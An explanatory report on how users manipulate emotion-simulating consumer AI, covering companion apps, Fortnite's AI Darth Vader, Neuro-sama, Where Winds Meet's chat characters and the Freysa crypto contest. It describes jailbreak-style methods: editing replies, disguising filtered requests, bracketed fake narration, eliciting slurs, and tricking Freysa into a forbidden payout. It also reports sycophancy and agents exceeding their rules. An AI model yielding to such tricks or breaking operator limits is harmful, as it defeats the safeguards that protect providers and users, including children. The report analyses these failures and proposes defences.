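# How users exploit consumer AI that simulates emotion

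## How emotion-simulating products work and how users test them

Emotion-simulating AI is software that expresses feelings or responds to its user's feelings, whether or not it feels anything itself. The best-known products are companions, which are chatbots that companies offer for ongoing friendship, romance or role-play. *Me Myself and AI* (2025), a study of these apps by the British think tank the Autonomy Institute, describes companions as artificial personas that run on large language models and often have human-like avatars, adjustable personalities and long-term memory. Game studios use similar technology in characters that talk with players, and media companies use it in AI performers.

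Some users manipulate an AI's simulated feelings to get something the provider did not mean to give, such as forbidden content, a game reward, a laugh or a particular kind of reassurance. An adversarial user deliberately seeks behaviour that the provider has tried to prevent, whatever the motive. A safeguard is any measure that limits harmful behaviour, from training and filters to age checks. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to do what its safeguards should stop.

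In February 2026, 4% of US adults said they use chatbots for companionship, according to the Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey of 5,119 people behind this figure. Estimates are higher when the question is broader. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) found that 20.2% of 2,002 British adults had ever tried an AI companion, though nearly a third of those had done so only once or twice. In this online panel, 92.7% had used a chatbot, a far higher share than in the American sample.

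The line between companion products and general assistants is also unclear, so both belong in this subject. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of chatbot users that drew on their own chat histories, 11.8% named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. Of the others, 47.8% had at least one conversation that looked like companionship.

### The parts of a companion

In an invented example, a man has talked for some weeks with Mara, an innkeeper character in a companion app. He asks for the story of the inn's first owner, which the app reserves for users at level five, but he is at level three. Mara replies that the story is for close friends. He answers that she called him a close friend yesterday, and that he has had a miserable day. Mara apologises for being cold and tells the story, and he taps the thumbs-up button.

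Mara's lines come from a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. The company defines her persona in written instructions placed ahead of the conversation: Mara runs an inn, is warm and loyal, and does not tell this story before level five. The model receives these instructions and the recent messages together in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Training teaches models to prioritize the company's instructions, but the rule about level five is still only one sentence in that text. Because the instructions also call for loyalty, a plea from a friend makes a loyal reply more likely, even if that means telling the story early.

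The app also has a memory: it saves information from earlier sessions and supplies it to the model in later ones, which is how yesterday's remark about close friends came back into the conversation. Replika, one of the longest-running companion apps, saves memories automatically and also lets users add them by hand, according to its help pages.

Mara's levels are a relationship score, a number that records how much a character "likes" the user and unlocks rewards. It is stored in an ordinary database outside the model. If the company had kept the story's text out of the context window until the database showed level five, users could not have obtained it by pleading, though the model might have made up a different story in response. Some levels in companion apps measure activity instead. Replika's *What is XP and how does it work?* describes points that depend only on how much a person chats,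 with no daily limit, so being charming doesn't earn more.

An input filter checks what the user writes before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the model's reply before it reaches the screen. Both are usually classifiers, smaller programs that sort content into allowed and forbidden. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). Character.AI, a platform on which users talk to thousands of invented characters, at one stage gave teenagers a separate model with both kinds of filter, as OODA Loop reported in *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens*. Neither filter had anything to catch in Mara's case, because the story was harmless and only its timing broke a rule.

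The last part is the thumbs-up. Companies collect ratings like this, and some use them to decide what later versions of the model should do more often.

### Why the replies convince

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, they have it predict each fragment of text in an enormous quantity of human writing from the text before it. Whenever the prediction is off, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Human writing is full of people comforting and forgiving each other, flirting and sulking, so a model that predicts it well has to be able to produce the sentence that a hurt friend would plausibly write next.

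The second stage tunes the model on human preferences. In the standard recipe, people compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a score $r$ that fits those choices, using the rule

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A reply that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should win about 88%. The developers then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher, with a penalty for departing too far from its earlier behaviour. If the people comparing replies like warmth, the model becomes warmer. If they also like being told they are right, it may become sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or the users' own interests.

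*Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) attributes companions' attentive manner to this second stage. That is a reasonable guess, but the researchers did not examine how these products were trained.

Neither stage can show whether the model feels anything, because prediction and preference scores both depend on the text alone. A system that felt lonely would get the same score for a sentence about loneliness as one that felt nothing, so the sentence is poor evidence either way. A character's claims about itself vary with the persona. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked several chatbots "are you human?" in November 2026. An Oscar Wilde character on Character.AI claimed to be quite human and to feel pain and joy. A chatbot on another service, Nastia, claimed to be not quite human but very much alive.

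People responded socially to computers long before today's emotion-simulating products existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that looked for keywords in what a person typed and turned the sentence into a question or a prompt to continue. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, who can plausibly respond by repeating a patient's words. ELIZA had no model of the conversation and had learned nothing from data. People confided in it anyway, which disturbed Weizenbaum. One of them was his secretary, who asked him to leave the room while she typed even though she knew he had written the program.

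Modern companions do much more to trigger that habit. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had labelled relevant to teenagers. They traced the sense of a mutual relationship to features that correspond closely to the parts of Mara: replies that answer what the user has just written, memory that creates a shared past, and a recognisable character to have the relationship with. The posters often knew that the companion was artificial but still described guilt, obligation or grief. People who post about such troubles are not typical users, but a survey by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found a similar pattern. In *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, from November 2026, half of the adults who had talked to an AI character felt emotionally connected to it, while only 14% sometimes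 forgot that it was an AI. At least a third therefore felt the connection without ever forgetting, though the group was small, probably fewer than 200 people.

### Three timescales of influence

How long a user's influence lasts depends on where the product stores it. Within a conversation, it is stored in the context window. The model continues the text there, which includes everything the user has written and every reply the model has given. An agreeable reply makes the next agreeable reply more likely, so rapport (the friendliness, shared identity and history of agreement that build up in a conversation) can affect a model without changing its weights. Editing the model's replies is a shortcut, because the model then continues from words it never produced. Character.AI allowed this, and some users rewrote replies to get past the limits on suggestive content, until the company restricted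 editing for teenagers, as TechRadar reported in *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*.

Chu and colleagues measured how context affects chatbots' replies in ordinary use. They collected over 30,000 screenshots of companion chats that people had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023, extracted the text, and ran an emotion classifier on each turn. The emotions the chatbots expressed over a conversation followed those of their own users more closely than those of randomly chosen users. When a user's message scored higher for joy, the reply's joy score rose by about a third as much; for anger, it rose by about a ninth as much. After a sudden burst of any of the eight emotions they tracked, the chatbot's next reply scored above its usual level for that emotion.

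Two people talking would probably show some of this too, and Chu and colleagues had no human conversations for comparison. Half of the exchanges were no more than five turns long, which is too short to reveal persona drift, the movement away from the intended persona that other researchers have measured in longer conversations. These effects disappear when a chat ends and its context is lost, unless the app has saved something.

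Memory lets a user's influence on a companion last from one session to the next. If Mara's app saves a note that the user is a close friend, the next conversation starts from that note, and the user doesn't have to persuade the companion again. The note may be wrong, because the app may have taken it from a joke, a role-play or a deliberate lie. Replika's help pages invite users to reinforce correct recollections by upvoting them, and Replika tells customers that by about level 30 the companion reflects their personality and preferences more clearly. This is the product's appeal for most people, but it also means that someone who patiently steers a companion in one direction may find that later conversations start with it already leaning that way. The effects are normally limited to that user's account, and deleting the memories at least partly reverses them.

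When a company trains on ratings or conversations from many users, the model's weights change, and everyone gets the altered model, including people who never rated a reply. The result is feedback-driven drift. One person's thumbs-up for Mara's story has almost no effect on training, but a million users who each reward a little extra indulgence can shift the product without meaning to, as seems to have happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update in 2025. A coordinated group can shift it on purpose. Clearing a chat or a memory does not undo the change; the company has to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version. Users can't easily tell the timescales apart, since a single upvote may adjust one companion's memory, enter a training set, or do both.

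### Who tests these systems, and for what

Pranksters want a reply worth showing to other people. Chu and colleagues looked at how Reddit users responded to screenshots of chatbot output that was sexual, violent, harassing or related to self-harm. Humour and entertainment was the largest theme, making up over a quarter of the topics they found. This kind of audience rewards pranksters with jokes and applause for the output the provider least wants, which gives the next prankster a reason to go further.

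Reward seekers care less about the reply than about what it unlocks, such as an item, a level or a new outfit for the character. They look for the easiest way to raise the score, and if a model rates how much the character "likes" them, that may be a particular way of talking.

Users seeking restricted intimacy want romantic or sexual role-play that the provider limits or forbids. In the Reddit screenshots, users mostly started it. In the opening turn, 674 user messages and 383 chatbot messages crossed the researchers' threshold for strongly sexual content; in the second turn, 295 user messages and 458 chatbot messages did. The chatbots played along with roughly 60 to 70% of sexual and violent messages and refused or deflected fewer than 10%, so many of these users needed no trick in 2022 and 2023. The exact shares are uncertain because people post striking exchanges more readily than dull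 ones, and because a language model sorted the responses and matched human judgement in only 61% of a checked sample.

Testers want to know where the limits are. Some are professional researchers or journalists, and others are hobbyists. Phillips's question to the Oscar Wilde character is a mild example of testing. A tester may send the same words as a prankster but report the result to the company instead of posting it on a forum.

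People in distress belong on the list for a different reason. They come for comfort, or for someone to listen to a thought they cannot tell anyone else, and when a safeguard interrupts, they may reword the message just to keep talking. Few people would call that an attack. The early companions served them badly. Chu and colleagues found that when users in the screenshots wrote about harming themselves, the companions politely refused about 12% of the time and gave an incoherent answer, or none, about 27% of the time.

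One person can have several of these aims at once, and they can change within an evening. Someone who starts by teasing a character may end up confiding in it. A filter that checks only the latest message has very little information for telling whether the user is joking or sincere.

### Where use becomes exploitation

In games, exploitation is hard to distinguish from ordinary play because deception is often part of the fun. A player might get a guard, played by a language model, to open a gate by claiming that the captain sent him. If the designers wrote a guard who can be fooled, this lie is part of the game. The player might instead type, in the voice of a narrator, that the guard has already agreed and the quest is over, and the game might hand out the reward. Both statements are false, but the first fools a character within the story, while the second exploits the model's tendency to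 treat whatever is in its context as true.

The fake narration is manipulation, meaning that it influences the target by exploiting a weakness in how it makes decisions instead of giving it good reasons. This definition does not require the target to have feelings, and it leaves open whether the player has done anything wrong. A player can fairly answer that games are for finding out what works, and if the studio never tried to prevent the trick, he is not an adversarial user either. Nobody loses much in a solo game, but this defense is weaker when the reward has a price or counts toward a leaderboard, because other players are then put at a disadvantage.

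Lonely users are harder to classify. A woman might ask her AI companion to lie beside her until she falls asleep, and a filter might block the message as sexual. If she rewrites it to explain that she only wants company, she is clarifying her request, which isn't exploitative. But if she wants a sexual scene that the app forbids, and rewords her request until the filter no longer recognises it, she is disguising what she wants. That makes her an adversarial user by the definition above, even if she harms nobody and would be surprised to be called one. The term describes what she does to the safeguard and isn't a judgement of her.

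The best single test seems to be whether a rewording informs the system or disguises the request, but the provider cannot see which it does. The company's records show a refusal, a second attempt and a reply for both women. Treating every second attempt as an attack would punish people for explaining themselves, but accepting every explanation would let through anyone who supplies one. The filter's accuracy also matters, because people whose innocent requests are often blocked learn to disguise them.

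## Fortnite's Darth Vader: a performing character tested by its audience

On 16 May 2025, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to Fortnite, an online shooting game popular with children. Epic Games' *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025) introduced him as a boss (a powerful opponent) whom players could recruit and then take turns talking to. A player pressed a button and spoke, and Vader answered aloud about the Force, the Galactic Empire or tactics for the end of the match. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a large language model, wrote the replies. A model from the voice company ElevenLabs turned them into speech in the voice of James Earl Jones, who had voiced Vader in the films and died in 2024. Jones's family had given permission.

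Players came to Vader for a performance rather than companionship, and the feelings he simulates are mostly pride and contempt. Pranksters among the players wanted to hear him say something that Disney, which owns the character, would hate.

### The first morning

Vader went live at 7 am Eastern time. By 8:30, according to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025), X users were sharing a clip in which the streamer Loserfruit swore at Vader while asking what he ate, and he replied with a swear word. About 40 minutes later, another user posted a clip of Vader saying a homophobic slur. At 11:19, Fortnite's official account announced a hotfix, a small correction released between regular updates, and said "this shouldn't happen again".

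Epic also told a Kotaku reporter that it had pushed the fix within 30 minutes of the swearing, according to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* (2025). The announcement came nearly three hours after the clip, but Epic could have made the fix before announcing it. The 30-minute figure is Epic's own claim.

The slur needed a separate fix. PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) quotes Fortnite's account as explaining that Vader "was replying to the player's prompt around 'carcinogens' in this context", and also describes racist slurs in other clips. The explanation largely settled GamesRadar+'s earlier doubt about whether someone had edited the footage. If Epic's 30-minute figure is right, the fix for swearing was in place by about nine o'clock, shortly before the slur clip appeared. Someone may have recorded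 the clip earlier, but it relied on a different trick, so a fix aimed at swearing would probably not have stopped it.

### A rebuke that broke the rule

Hypex, a well-known Fortnite leaker, posted what he said were Vader's instructions, which were to avoid sexual or romantic language, stay off the subject of terrorism, and "never say or repeat any offensive word". If the leak is genuine, whoever wrote "repeat" foresaw almost exactly what Loserfruit would get Vader to do. He quoted her swearing back to her and added that "such vulgarity does not become you".

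The line suits Vader. He is formal, haughty and quick to correct inferiors, so he might well repeat the offending word before condemning it. Stern people in human writing often do the same, because in most settings mentioning a word is different from using it. A headteacher who reads out graffiti, for example, hasn't sworn at anybody. But in a game that children play, mentioning the word is as bad as using it, so the rule has to cover anything the character says aloud.

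The violation came from staying in character. The model was instructed to play a persona and keep its language clean, and its reply suited the persona but broke the language rule. A duller Vader who ignored the swearing and talked about food would have followed the rule. The reply also made a better clip, since much of the joke was hearing that solemn voice say the word.

### What each layer can catch

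Epic executive Saxs Persson later told The Verge, in an interview that Techyes reposted, that the team had built multiple layers of safety checks. The leaked instructions, Epic's later documentation and the events of that morning suggest there were three layers: instructions to the model, filters around it, and corrections after something goes wrong.

Instructions cover the most cases, because the model can apply them to wordings nobody anticipated. An instruction to avoid romance, for example, covers thousands of possible questions. But instructions only make some replies less likely. Vader's instructions didn't stop him from swearing, and in another clip Loserfruit got him to discuss romantic partners.

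Filters can block a reply even when the model fails to follow its instructions. Epic Games' *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*, the documentation for the talking characters that came after Vader, describes "safety layers and filters on top of the model". Epic may have set up Vader's differently. The simplest kind of filter checks each reply against a list of banned words before the voice model speaks it. Such a list would have blocked the rebuke regardless of its tone, so Vader probably had no such list at launch or an incomplete one. A classifier that judges the meaning of a whole sentence might have let the rebuke through because it expressed disapproval of swearing.

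The slur is harder for filters to catch. Players asked about a harmless subject for which the everyday word in one country is a slur in another. The question contained nothing for an input filter to flag, and a classifier that evaluates meaning could pass the answer as accurate vocabulary. A word list would catch the slur if someone had thought to include it. The list would also block the word's innocent sense, but that hardly matters in a shooting game.

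PC Gamer also saw signs that players had got Vader to say names that look ordinary in writing but sound obscene when spoken. A filter that compares spellings will miss any such name that isn't on its list. To catch new ones, a company would have to check how each line sounds, and live conversation leaves little time for extra checks.

Reports and hotfixes can address anything players notice, but only after someone has heard it. Disney announced that players could report Vader's remarks and that Epic would not store their audio or transcripts of the conversations. This protects children's privacy, but it meant Epic could not search old conversations for failures and had to rely on reports and public clips. For the newer characters, a report sends Epic a text log of the exchange, which it uses to improve the safeguards. Epic also required parental permission for players under 13, or under a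 higher age where a country sets one, which limits who can talk to Vader but doesn't affect what he says.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Even good layers face a problem of scale. Suppose that one attempt in 200 gets a forbidden word out of the character, and that attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. Each attempt then fails with probability 0.995. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

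$$1 - 0.995^{1000} \approx 99.3\%$$

If one attempt in 200 got past the safeguards, the chance of at least one success would pass 50% at the 139th attempt. If Epic made the safeguards ten times better, so that only one attempt in 2,000 worked, the chance of a success within 1,000 attempts would fall to about 39%, but within 10,000 attempts it would be 99.3%. These rates are invented for illustration. The number of attempts is more realistic, since Disney expected millions of players to meet the character.

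Real attempts are not independent, because everyone talks to the same model behind the same filters. A wording that fails for one player will probably fail for most, so a thousand people trying the same insult amount to far fewer than a thousand separate tests. This can make the 99.3% too high. If the safeguards are equally likely to be perfect or to let through one attempt in 100, the average rate is still one in 200, but the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts is only about 50%, because half the time no attempt can succeed. When the safeguards are imperfect, players get through about ten times, compared with five in the first calculation.

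Clips make the problem worse because players can copy a wording that worked instead of guessing. Suppose a wording from a clip works half the time. The next 100 people who try it will get about 50 successes, where 100 guesses at the original rate would probably have produced one or none. Players also learn from near misses, so the success rate can climb before anyone posts a clip. Only the players learned from these attempts. Nintendo Life reported that Epic promised not to train AI models on conversations with Vader, so the attempts did not change the model's weights.

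How much this matters depends on the harm. One successful attempt is enough to embarrass Disney, because a clip of it reaches people who have never opened the game. For a child in a match, how often the character says such things matters more, and it says them more often when players copy what worked.

### Neuro-sama, an earlier performer

More than two years before Vader, a live audience provoked Neuro-sama, an AI VTuber. VTubers are streamers who appear as animated characters. A human usually performs the character, but a language model generates Neuro-sama's lines. Her creator, a programmer known as Vedal, began streaming her conversations with viewers on Twitch in December 2022. On 28 December, someone asked her about the Holocaust, and she replied that she wasn't sure she believed in it. Anime News Network (2023) noted that Twitch's rules prohibit genocide denial.

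On 11 January 2023 Twitch suspended the channel for two weeks for hateful conduct. Many people blamed the Holocaust remark, but that was already two weeks old. Kotaku's *AI Vtuber Banned For Hateful Conduct Now Undistinguishable From Real Twitch Stars* (2023) quotes a message in which Vedal told fans he was not sure of the reason. MeinMMO's *Viewers extract terrible statements from AI streamer on Twitch* also described the trigger as unknown, though it portrayed viewers as coaxing her into controversial statements. The Holocaust exchange seems to have involved little coaxing, since Kotaku mentions only a viewer who asked her about it.

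Vedal had already improved the chat filters and her responses after that remark. He had less reason than Epic to make his character perfectly safe because, as Kotaku observed, some viewers clearly watched to see her go off script. For *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (2025), Ye, Chen and colleagues later surveyed 334 of her fans. When asked what first attracted them, 90% picked out the unpredictable, surprising atmosphere and 92% rated the fun interaction between the community and the AI as important. One of the 12 fans they interviewed counted getting past filters among her memorable feats. The researchers recruited through fan groups, and over half of the respondents watched almost every day, so the results reflect the tastes of devoted fans.

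A clip of a character misbehaving is bad publicity for Epic, but it can attract new viewers to a streamer like Neuro-sama, although the worst clips can also get the streamer banned. Nearly all respondents (96%) had discovered her through recommendations on video platforms, and Ye and colleagues take this to show the importance of short, shareable clips. She also has many chances to misbehave. In eight ordinary streams totalling less than 21 hours, the researchers collected 550,628 chat messages, more than seven a second. She can answer only a fraction of them, and many must be jokes or cheering, but everyone watching hears each answer at once.

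### The union's complaint

Vader also led to a labour dispute, which news coverage often mentioned alongside the slurs. On 19 May 2025 the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labour practice charge against Llama Productions, the Epic subsidiary that employs performers for Fortnite under a union contract. In its statement, the union welcomed digital replicas that performers and their estates control, but objected that the company had replaced human performers' work with AI without giving notice or bargaining over terms. It also mentioned the actors who had matched Jones's Vader in earlier games. Proskauer's *SAG-AFTRA Strikes Back*, a law firm's commentary, also describes the dispute as mainly about the process rather than the technology.

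It is unclear whether the union withdrew its charge. Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* (2025) relayed posts from 31 July saying that the union had done so, a few weeks after its members approved a new video-game contract with terms on AI. Neither side had confirmed the withdrawal. The official docket, NLRB's *Llama Productions LLC* (2025), lists the case as open and shows no withdrawal, though it does not include every action.

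The union would have had the same grievance even if Vader had never sworn, so a deal with the union would not have prevented the slurs. The old method of having an actor record a fixed script would have avoided both problems, because an actor would have done the work and players couldn't have changed the lines.

### Patching words

Persson called the episode a "learning experience". He argued that Epic does its best on day one, but that being ready to fix problems quickly matters more. The scale of play partly supports his argument. Testers could hardly have tried everything that players tried in the first 90 minutes, and once a clip is out, copying may account for most of the later successes. Blocking the copied wording early would then prevent many of them, even if it does nothing else.

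PC Gamer treated players' ability to coax any slurs out of Vader as proof that generative AI is unreliable in consumer products. Banning a word does not change the behavior that let players elicit it. Vader may still quote people when he scolds them, harmless questions may still have offensive answers, and some names will still be offensive only when he says them aloud. Epic did not explain what it had changed, so its fixes may have been broader than they looked, but its statement about the slur promised only that Vader would not "respond that way". A more general fix would stop Vader from quoting players when he scolds them and would check how each line sounds, though it would make him somewhat slower and less witty.

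Fast patching seems a reasonable policy for swearing, because each failure does little damage and the company can stop it from spreading. It is a poor policy where a single failure can do lasting harm. Failures also matter more when a game character can hand out rewards.

In April 2026, Epic let people who build their own Fortnite levels, which it calls islands, start experimenting with AI characters, and it set some limits in advance. Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026) forbids these creators to make personas that give medical or mental health guidance or that role-play as romantic partners. Wccftech's *Fortnite UEFN Gets AI-Powered NPC Conversations* reported that breaking the rules can lead to penalties up to an account ban. If a player expresses thoughts of self-harm, the characters are meant to direct them to professional help.

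Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026) then announced that the feature was opening to the public and that 36 Fortnite characters had voices built from the performances of actors who had agreed to this use. VGC's *Fortnite has started adding AI voices to its NPCs* (2026) said it was unclear whether those actors belonged to a union.

The expansion also makes the rebuke problem harder to patch. Epic wrote Vader's persona and could correct it in one place. Now thousands of creators can write their own personas, any of which may break a rule by staying in character. Epic anticipated deliberate cases by also banning personas designed to get around the filters, but Vader's rebuke was unintentional.

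## Where Winds Meet and Ani: relationship scores that users can talk up

In Where Winds Meet, a Chinese role-playing game, players receive gifts if they persuade an AI character to like them, which gives them a reason to fool it. Everstone Studio developed the game, and NetEase, a large Chinese games company, published it. It is set in tenth-century China and belongs to wuxia, a genre about wandering martial-arts heroes. The international version launched on 14 November 2025 (PlayStation Blog's *Where Winds Meet*, 2025), almost a year after the Chinese one. It attracted more than 15 million players in its first month, according to TechNode's *NetEase's Where Winds Meet reaches 15 million global players within first month* (2025).

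### How a conversation earns a gift

Most characters in *Where Winds Meet* follow scripts. Some, which the game marks, open a chat window where the player can type or dictate anything, and a large language model writes the replies. A hint above the window suggests a goal, such as cheering someone up. According to All Things How's player's guide, *Where Winds Meet AI chat turns NPCs into improv partners*, each of these characters has a hidden condition, a result that the conversation must reach. When the player reaches it, the character's affection rises and the chat closes. Affection raises the player's rank from Stranger through Friend to Revered, and a befriended character sends small gifts every week by in-game mail.

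Zhao Dali, a guard, trains hard but thinks he will never find a wife. If the player leaves him believing that he has a chance, his gifts include a card that adds one point to the player's Musicality. Li Laizuo, an officer in love with his own "vision", is harder to win over. The hint is to pose as his superior, but the player must also get Li to agree to carry out an order that he would not have chosen. Players who praised him or accepted his excuses got nothing. A reset button clears the conversation, so a player who fails loses only time.

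Guide writers inferred these rules from results and don't fully agree on them. All Things How's *Where Winds Meet's AI NPCs Are Already Being Pushed* suggested that the length and intensity of a conversation mattered more than its content. But friendly talk alone did not move Li, which is evidence that the game checks for a specific condition. The check seems to make mistakes, though. In RPGFan's *Why We Don't Want LLMs in RPGs*, Pete Leavitt says he told Zhao that a strong and righteous man stood a good chance of finding someone. Zhao replied that he would hold on to hope, which sounds like the required result. But the chat stayed open, and Zhao kept asking why Leavitt was in such a hurry until Leavitt quit.

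### Rewards for things that never happened

Within days, players found ways to collect rewards without doing the tasks. The most effective was to copy how the characters describe their own gestures, which is in brackets. If a player described an event in the same form, the character would treat it as real. Notebookcheck's *Players learn how to outwit every NPC in Where Winds Meet* describes a character called Lie Buxi, who was searching for her two missing brothers. A player wrote in brackets that they had turned up, and she thanked him and the quest ended. He later used the same method to make her father appear.

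Like the player who got past the guard, this one narrated events as the author would, and characters in a story don't dispute what the author says has happened. Everstone could strip brackets from players' messages, but some players succeeded without them. Players who promised food to a hungry family gained reputation without handing any over. Convincing Zhao that a woman nearby was secretly in love with him raised his friendship score to the maximum.

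PCGamesN described another method, in which the player repeats the character's last few words as a question until the character expresses gratitude and ends the conversation. This method involves no false claim, and it suggests that the check sometimes responds to a conversation that merely sounds finished.

In the best-known conversation, a Reddit user quoted in PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs* told Zhao that the player's character was pregnant with his child, demanded child support, and then told him that the child had died. Zhao accepted each claim. He blamed himself for being absent, and when he heard of the death, he wept and called himself a failure. GamingBolt's *What's the Deal With Where Winds Meet's NPC Chatbots?* (2025) pointed out that the child was 25 years old by then. When the player finally told Zhao that he was a chatbot in a game, he gave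 a speech about chains and an empty void and promised to obey.

The player said Zhao's friendship rose several ranks during the conversation. The conversation should have failed a check for renewed hope, so either intensity does count or the check is very lenient.

After a few days, some players found the characters harder to distract. Boatmen, for example, would discuss only boats, so the developers seemed to be tightening the instructions. Tighter instructions would help against an invented pregnancy, but much less with Lie Buxi, because a claim that her brothers have returned is on topic for her.

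### What players and critics made of it

In *Where Winds Meet AI Chatbot NPCs Are Unironically The Game's Best Feature*, De Meo, writing for Wccftech, counts the characters among the best things in the game. He liked both the kind and the cruel conversations, and he liked that one character eventually attacked after a player kept taunting it. A player quoted in PCGamesN's *Wuxia action RPG Where Winds Meet rockets up the Steam charts* tried to turn a cook into a vegan and drew up an advertising strategy for a woodcutter. This player thought the combat was poor and the conversations were the most fun part of the game. Another player, in Racinowska's *Can players get on board with AI in games?*, was surprised to enjoy "giving life advice to AI bots".

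Leavitt was charmed for a few lines and then lost interest. He could tell that writers had given the model a story about loneliness, but he never felt that he was talking to someone. A PCGamesN colleague who tried to console a lonely man in a preview version had noticed an "oddly specific yet hollow tone". All Things How objected that a guard who can be convinced of almost anything seems like "a generic chatbot wearing a costume". GamesRadar+ reported in *Where Winds Meet players find a way to skip side quests* that some players called the characters horrifying, although it thought most people put up with them in exchange for a lavish free game.

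These are individual opinions, and the game's good overall ratings don't settle the disagreement because they also cover its combat and scenery. Both camps seem to be describing the same thing, that the characters accept nearly anything they are told. This makes a character a good partner for a joke, since the player supplies the ideas, but it disappoints anyone who hoped to meet a person some writer had imagined.

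The tricks themselves bothered few people. Spilled's *Players use Metal Gear Solid dialogue trick to farm rewards* notes that the tricks affect only optional chats with minor rewards.

### One quest, judged twice

Spilled also blames a design in which the language model judges whether a conversation has succeeded without checking whether the player did anything. If that is right, the model has two conflicting jobs. As Lie Buxi, it should accept what the player says and build on it, but as judge of the quest, it should doubt any claim that would earn the player a reward. It has to judge those claims using only what the player types, even though the player wants the reward.

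The search for Lie's brothers shows how this goes wrong, though the mechanism described here is a simplified guess at the real one. The model's instructions describe the search and tell it to report success once the brothers are back. The player types that the brothers have just walked in, although nothing in the game world has changed. The context window now contains a sister's search followed by a reunion, so the most likely next line expresses relief and thanks. The model also reports success, because the text describes the brothers as back. The game then raises Lie's affection and puts the player on her gift list.

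Having a second model make the decision would separate the jobs but not change the evidence. The second model would be given the same conversation, in which the brothers arrive and Lie's thanks appear to confirm it.

Suppose the game keeps a record of where each brother is. Ordinary program code updates it only when something happens in the game world, such as the player finding a brother in a cave and walking him home. The player types the same sentence as before, but the game adds a line to the model's context, before it answers, stating that both brothers are still missing. Lie will probably look around and see nobody. Even if the model has her weep with joy, the code checks the record and gives the player nothing because both brothers are still missing. Once the player really brings them home, the code gives the reward and adds their return to the model's context, so that Lie can thank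 the player for it.

*AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of software built around language models, describes this kind of design, which connects game characters to the quest structure, the inventory and a log of events. A separate step can check a character's statements against the facts before the player sees them. ConsolePCGaming's *Where Winds Meet players are literally confusing AI NPCs into giving rewards* predicted that Everstone would either check players' claims more strictly or switch to inventory checks and explicit quest markers. The obstacle is the extra work, since someone has to build the cave, the brothers and the code that tracks them, whereas a chat quest needs little more than a persona and a hint.

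*State-Inference-Based Prompting for Natural Language Trading with Game NPCs* (2025) presents a shopkeeper whose model infers the stage of a sale from the dialogue alone. Its rules are meant to prevent accidental purchases, and the arithmetic is done outside the model's free text. This design is sensible for honest customers, but a customer who lies about what was agreed is harder to deal with, because the lie becomes part of the dialogue the model relies on.

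Even if a game keeps an accurate record, its characters can still promise things that the game will not deliver, which gives players a fair complaint. *Interactive AI NPCs Powered by LLMs* (2025), a report on an entry in a game-dialogue competition, includes a character whose guild pays adventurers in gold and offers no special items. After extra training for role-play, the researchers' model answered a question about rewards by dramatically describing rare weapons and magic items. Another language model, acting as judge, still preferred the trained version to the untrained one in 85.4% of comparisons. The researchers concluded that their model had learned to exploit superficial biases more than to converse better.

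Some conditions also involve no event that the game could record. Zhao's quest is about his confidence, which exists only in the conversation. The designers could replace it with an act, such as entering him in a tournament, but then the player would no longer be comforting him. Or they could let a model judge the conversation and keep the prize small, which is close to what Where Winds Meet does. Relying strictly on recorded events would also rule out good solutions that nobody planned for, so a player who gently persuaded Lie to stop waiting for her brothers and get on with her life would earn nothing.

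The record also has to be one that the model can't update. Otherwise, a player could change it by persuading the model.

### Freysa's 482 attempts

The public Freysa contest in late 2024 tested that weakness with real money. Players paid a rising fee for each message in which they tried to talk Freysa, an AI agent, into handing over the pot of cryptocurrency it controlled. Its public instructions forbade this under any circumstances. But the same model that chatted with players could also release the money by calling a function, as SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa* explains. The surrounding code would carry out any transfer the model approved.

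In the first round, 195 players made 482 attempts, and one succeeded. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* describes some of the failures, including players who posed as security auditors. The Block's *Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans* reports that the winner tricked Freysa into believing that the function for approving transfers also applied to incoming money, then offered a $100 donation. Freysa approved the donation as an incoming transfer and paid out $47,316.05.

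This is closer to the trick with Lie's brothers than to pleading. Once Freysa accepted the false description, approving the donation seemed to be allowed, so the winner did not have to talk it out of its rule. In the same way, thanking the player seemed natural once the brothers were "there". A better design would have had ordinary code refuse every outgoing payment, but then nobody could have won the contest.

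One success in 482 attempts is about 0.2%, but this estimate is very rough because the contest stopped at its first success. If every attempt had the same chance of working, the 95% confidence interval would run from about one in 19,000 to one in 130. The attempts also differed. The last message cost $449.22, so players had reason to think carefully before sending one, and the growing prize may have attracted more skilled people. In Where Winds Meet, attempts are free and players share the methods that work.

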